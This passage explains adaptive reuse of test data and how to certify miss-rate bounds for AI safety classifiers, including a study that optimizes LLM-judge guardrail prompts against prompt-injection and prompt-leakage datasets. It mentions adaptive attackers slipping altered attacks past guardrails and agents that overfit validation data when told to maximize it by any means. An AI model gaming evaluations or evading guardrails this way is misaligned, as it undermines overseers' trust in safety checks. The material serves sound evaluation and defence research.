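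Without this protection, an attacker can make a leaderboard report a misleadingly low error rate, as Blum and Hardt show. Their attacker submitted random guesses at 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, kept the guesses that scored better than 50%, and combined them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard reported an error rate well below 50% for the combined guesses, although their error rate on 8,000 other labels was still about 50%. The Ladder's score had only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced nearly the same ranking. The Ladder's formal guarantee is of little use for a small safety test, however, because it allows errors of more than 35 percentage points for 20 submissions and 500 prompts.

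Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that earlier worst-case guarantees often did no better than using a new batch for each question. Their alternative, Guess-and-Check, works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into a guess set and a holdout set.
2. For each question, use the guess set to propose an estimate and a margin of error. Any method of guessing is allowed.
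3. If the holdout data confirm the proposal, release it unchanged.
4. If they do not, release a rounded estimate from the holdout data and apply a stricter confidence level to later questions.

A successful check reveals only that the guess was good enough. The proof counts the possible histories of successes, failures and rounded answers, and divides δ among them. In simulations with up to 40,000 questions, the method outperformed the simple baselines once there were about 2,000 examples. It answered roughly 100 times as many questions as the best worst-case guarantee allows for one standard method of adding noise.

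### How much overfitting happens in practice

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image collections and found almost exactly the same ranking of models. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, a review by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) summarizes a study of about a hundred competitions that also found little overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good training settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them.

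Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five datasets. For each group of 30 settings, they compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported accuracy on every dataset, but usually by less than the variation between random splits of the data. When they chose the settings for all the models on the test set, the ranking hardly changed.

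A correct ranking of classifiers is not enough for a safety bound. If reusing the test set makes every classifier's measured miss rate one percentage point too low, the ranking is still right, but a claim that the best classifier misses less than 1% of attacks may be false.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. A second explanation is that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that developed machine-learning models. Agents that were told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error was 2.4 percentage points at the first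 improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. The reassuring studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a developer trains on the test prompts.

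Detailed feedback also weakens the Ladder explanation. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards that score models on several criteria, so that many submissions can each be the best under some weighting of those criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed in the worst case grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the size needed grows with √k.

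Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks that had five to ten criteria each. When the leaderboard reported only record overall scores, the attack produced a false winner in an average of 49% of trials. When it reported the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks, the average was 95%. They leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors. A team that tracks a guardrail's false alarms and its miss rate for each attack type gets this kind of detailed feedback.

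### Certified instructions for a guardrail

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to safety classifiers. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model that reads a text and answers "block" or "allow". It gives no score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can change its behaviour only by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it what to block.

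In their simpler procedure, CPS, an automatic optimizer uses training data to write 20 sets of instructions. The researchers then calculate an exact binomial bound for each set on separate certification data, using δ/20 as the failure probability, as in Learn-then-Test. Among the sets whose bound is within the chosen miss limit, CPS selects the one with the fewest false alarms.

CPS can fail if none of the 20 sets is good enough. CRISP, the adaptive procedure, therefore uses the certification results to guide further rewriting. In each round, a language model rewrites one certified set to reduce false alarms and one uncertified set to reduce misses. The examples it sees come only from the training data. A version of Guess-and-Check controls access to the certification attacks:

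1. Calculate an exact upper bound on the miss rate from the training attacks. If it is above the limit, reject the instructions without consulting the certification attacks.
2. Otherwise, calculate the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, release the training bound.
3. If it is not, release a rounded certification miss rate plus a margin, and use a stricter confidence level from then on.

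The training bound is not valid on its own, because the rewriting used the training attacks. It becomes valid when the check shows that it is more conservative than the certification bound. As in the tree of possible classifiers, the training data, the random choices and the history of answers determine each set of instructions that CRISP could submit. The failure probabilities along all possible histories add up to at most δ.

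Both procedures guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified set of instructions has a true miss rate within the limit. The study used δ = 10%, which gives 90% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the certification attacks are i.i.d. draws from the same source as future attacks.

The researchers used four datasets. BIPIA contains documents with hidden instructions, and Deepset contains direct attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The other two contain chatbot replies that may reveal a confidential system prompt or sensitive personal information. The certification data included 903, 149, 140 and 889 attacks respectively. These were the miss rates on separate test data, with CPS first and CRISP second:

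| Dataset and judge model | 10% limit | 20% limit | 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, gpt-4o-mini | 6% / 2% | 12% / 11% | 25% / 20% |
| BIPIA, gpt-5.4-mini | None / 1% | None / 14% | 17% / 18% |
| Deepset, gpt-4o-mini | None / 2% | 5% / 13% | 16% / 11% |
| Deepset, gpt-5.4-mini | None / 4% | 9% / 5% | 15% / 9% |
| System-prompt leakage, gpt-5.4-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 21% / 8% |
| Sensitive information, gpt-5.4-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 15% / 22% |

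Every certified set of instructions stayed within its limit. CPS certified nothing in four of the twelve prompt-injection settings (the BIPIA and Deepset results), while CRISP certified at least one set in all twelve. Some test sets were small. Deepset had only 55 test attacks, and 7 misses alone would give a 95% upper bound of about 23%, above the 20% limit.

To test the guarantee further, the researchers redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each version. With a 20% limit, CRISP certified nothing in one run and met the limit in the other 49, with an average miss rate of 9%. With a 30% limit, it met the limit in all 50 runs, with an average miss rate of 15%. Both averages are far below the limits, so the procedure is quite conservative.

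The small certification set explains part of CPS's difficulty on Deepset. To meet a 10% limit there, a single set of instructions fixed in advance could miss up to 9 of the 149 attacks. Allowing for 20 candidates reduces this to 5. Reuse also loosens CRISP's bounds. By its fifth use of the Deepset certification attacks, the confidence level is so strict that even a perfect result on the 58 training attacks gives a bound of 10.6%, which is above the 10% limit.

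Strict limits also caused many false alarms. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, CRISP's instructions for the 10% limit blocked 42% of harmless documents, compared with 14% for the 30% limit.

Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate. The certificate also does not cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail. In an extra experiment, presented as a robustness check and not as part of the guarantee, an attacker could try up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 attacks. The instructions for the 10% limit let through a version of at most 7% of the attacks, compared with about 80% for the instructions from two ordinary optimizers. However, the instructions for the 10% limit also blocked 42% of harmless documents.

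### Patching and retesting

Suppose a red team finds 40 prompts that a classifier misses, and the developer trains a patched version on them. Even if the new version catches all 40, the result gives no bound on its miss rate for other prompts, because the blocklist from the earlier example would pass the same test.

The simple bound applies again if the developer finishes the patch and freezes the classifier before the evaluator tests it on a fresh random sample from Q. With 500 draws and no misses, the miss rate on Q is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. This holds however adaptively the red team found the original 40 prompts and however many patches the developer tried, provided that none of this work used the new sample. Holding back a random part of the red team's own corpus would give a bound for that corpus only.

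The evaluator should keep the sample sealed until the test. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because a classifier may be built on a model that was trained on the test data before the developer started work. In tests on 20 benchmarks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some publicly released base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers.

If the patched classifier fails, the developer will want to read the new misses and use them for another patch. After doing so, the developer can no longer use the same sample to certify the next version. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using that round's test set only for development.

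Attempts still need to be counted when each one uses a fresh sample. A developer who keeps patching and drawing new samples will eventually get a clean one by luck, even if every version has a miss rate slightly above 0.6%. Allowing for 20 attempts gives a bound of 1.2%, the same as reusing one sample and stopping at the first pass. The 20 fresh samples require 10,000 prompts instead of 500, but they let the developer read every miss after each failed test. An evaluator who expects to need only a few attempts can give half of δ to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. A clean sample of 500 then gives a bound of 0.74% on the first attempt, 0.87% on the second and 1.01% on the third.

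A developer can sometimes use old test results to answer a narrower question, such as whether an update is better than the version it replaces. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who tests several models on one set of examples, picks the highest scorer and then trains an update of it. The winner's score probably includes some luck, which makes the update harder to approve. They prove that an exact test can reuse the old examples with at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than the winner. The winner's answers are already recorded, so 256 new model evaluations give 256 comparisons, whereas testing both models on new examples would give 128.

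The proof assumes that the developer chose how to update each model, including its training data, independently of the test examples. A patch trained on the misses in that test set violates this condition. Chen and Li's test also only compares two versions with each other, so a developer who needs an upper limit on the new version's miss rate still has to use a fresh sample.
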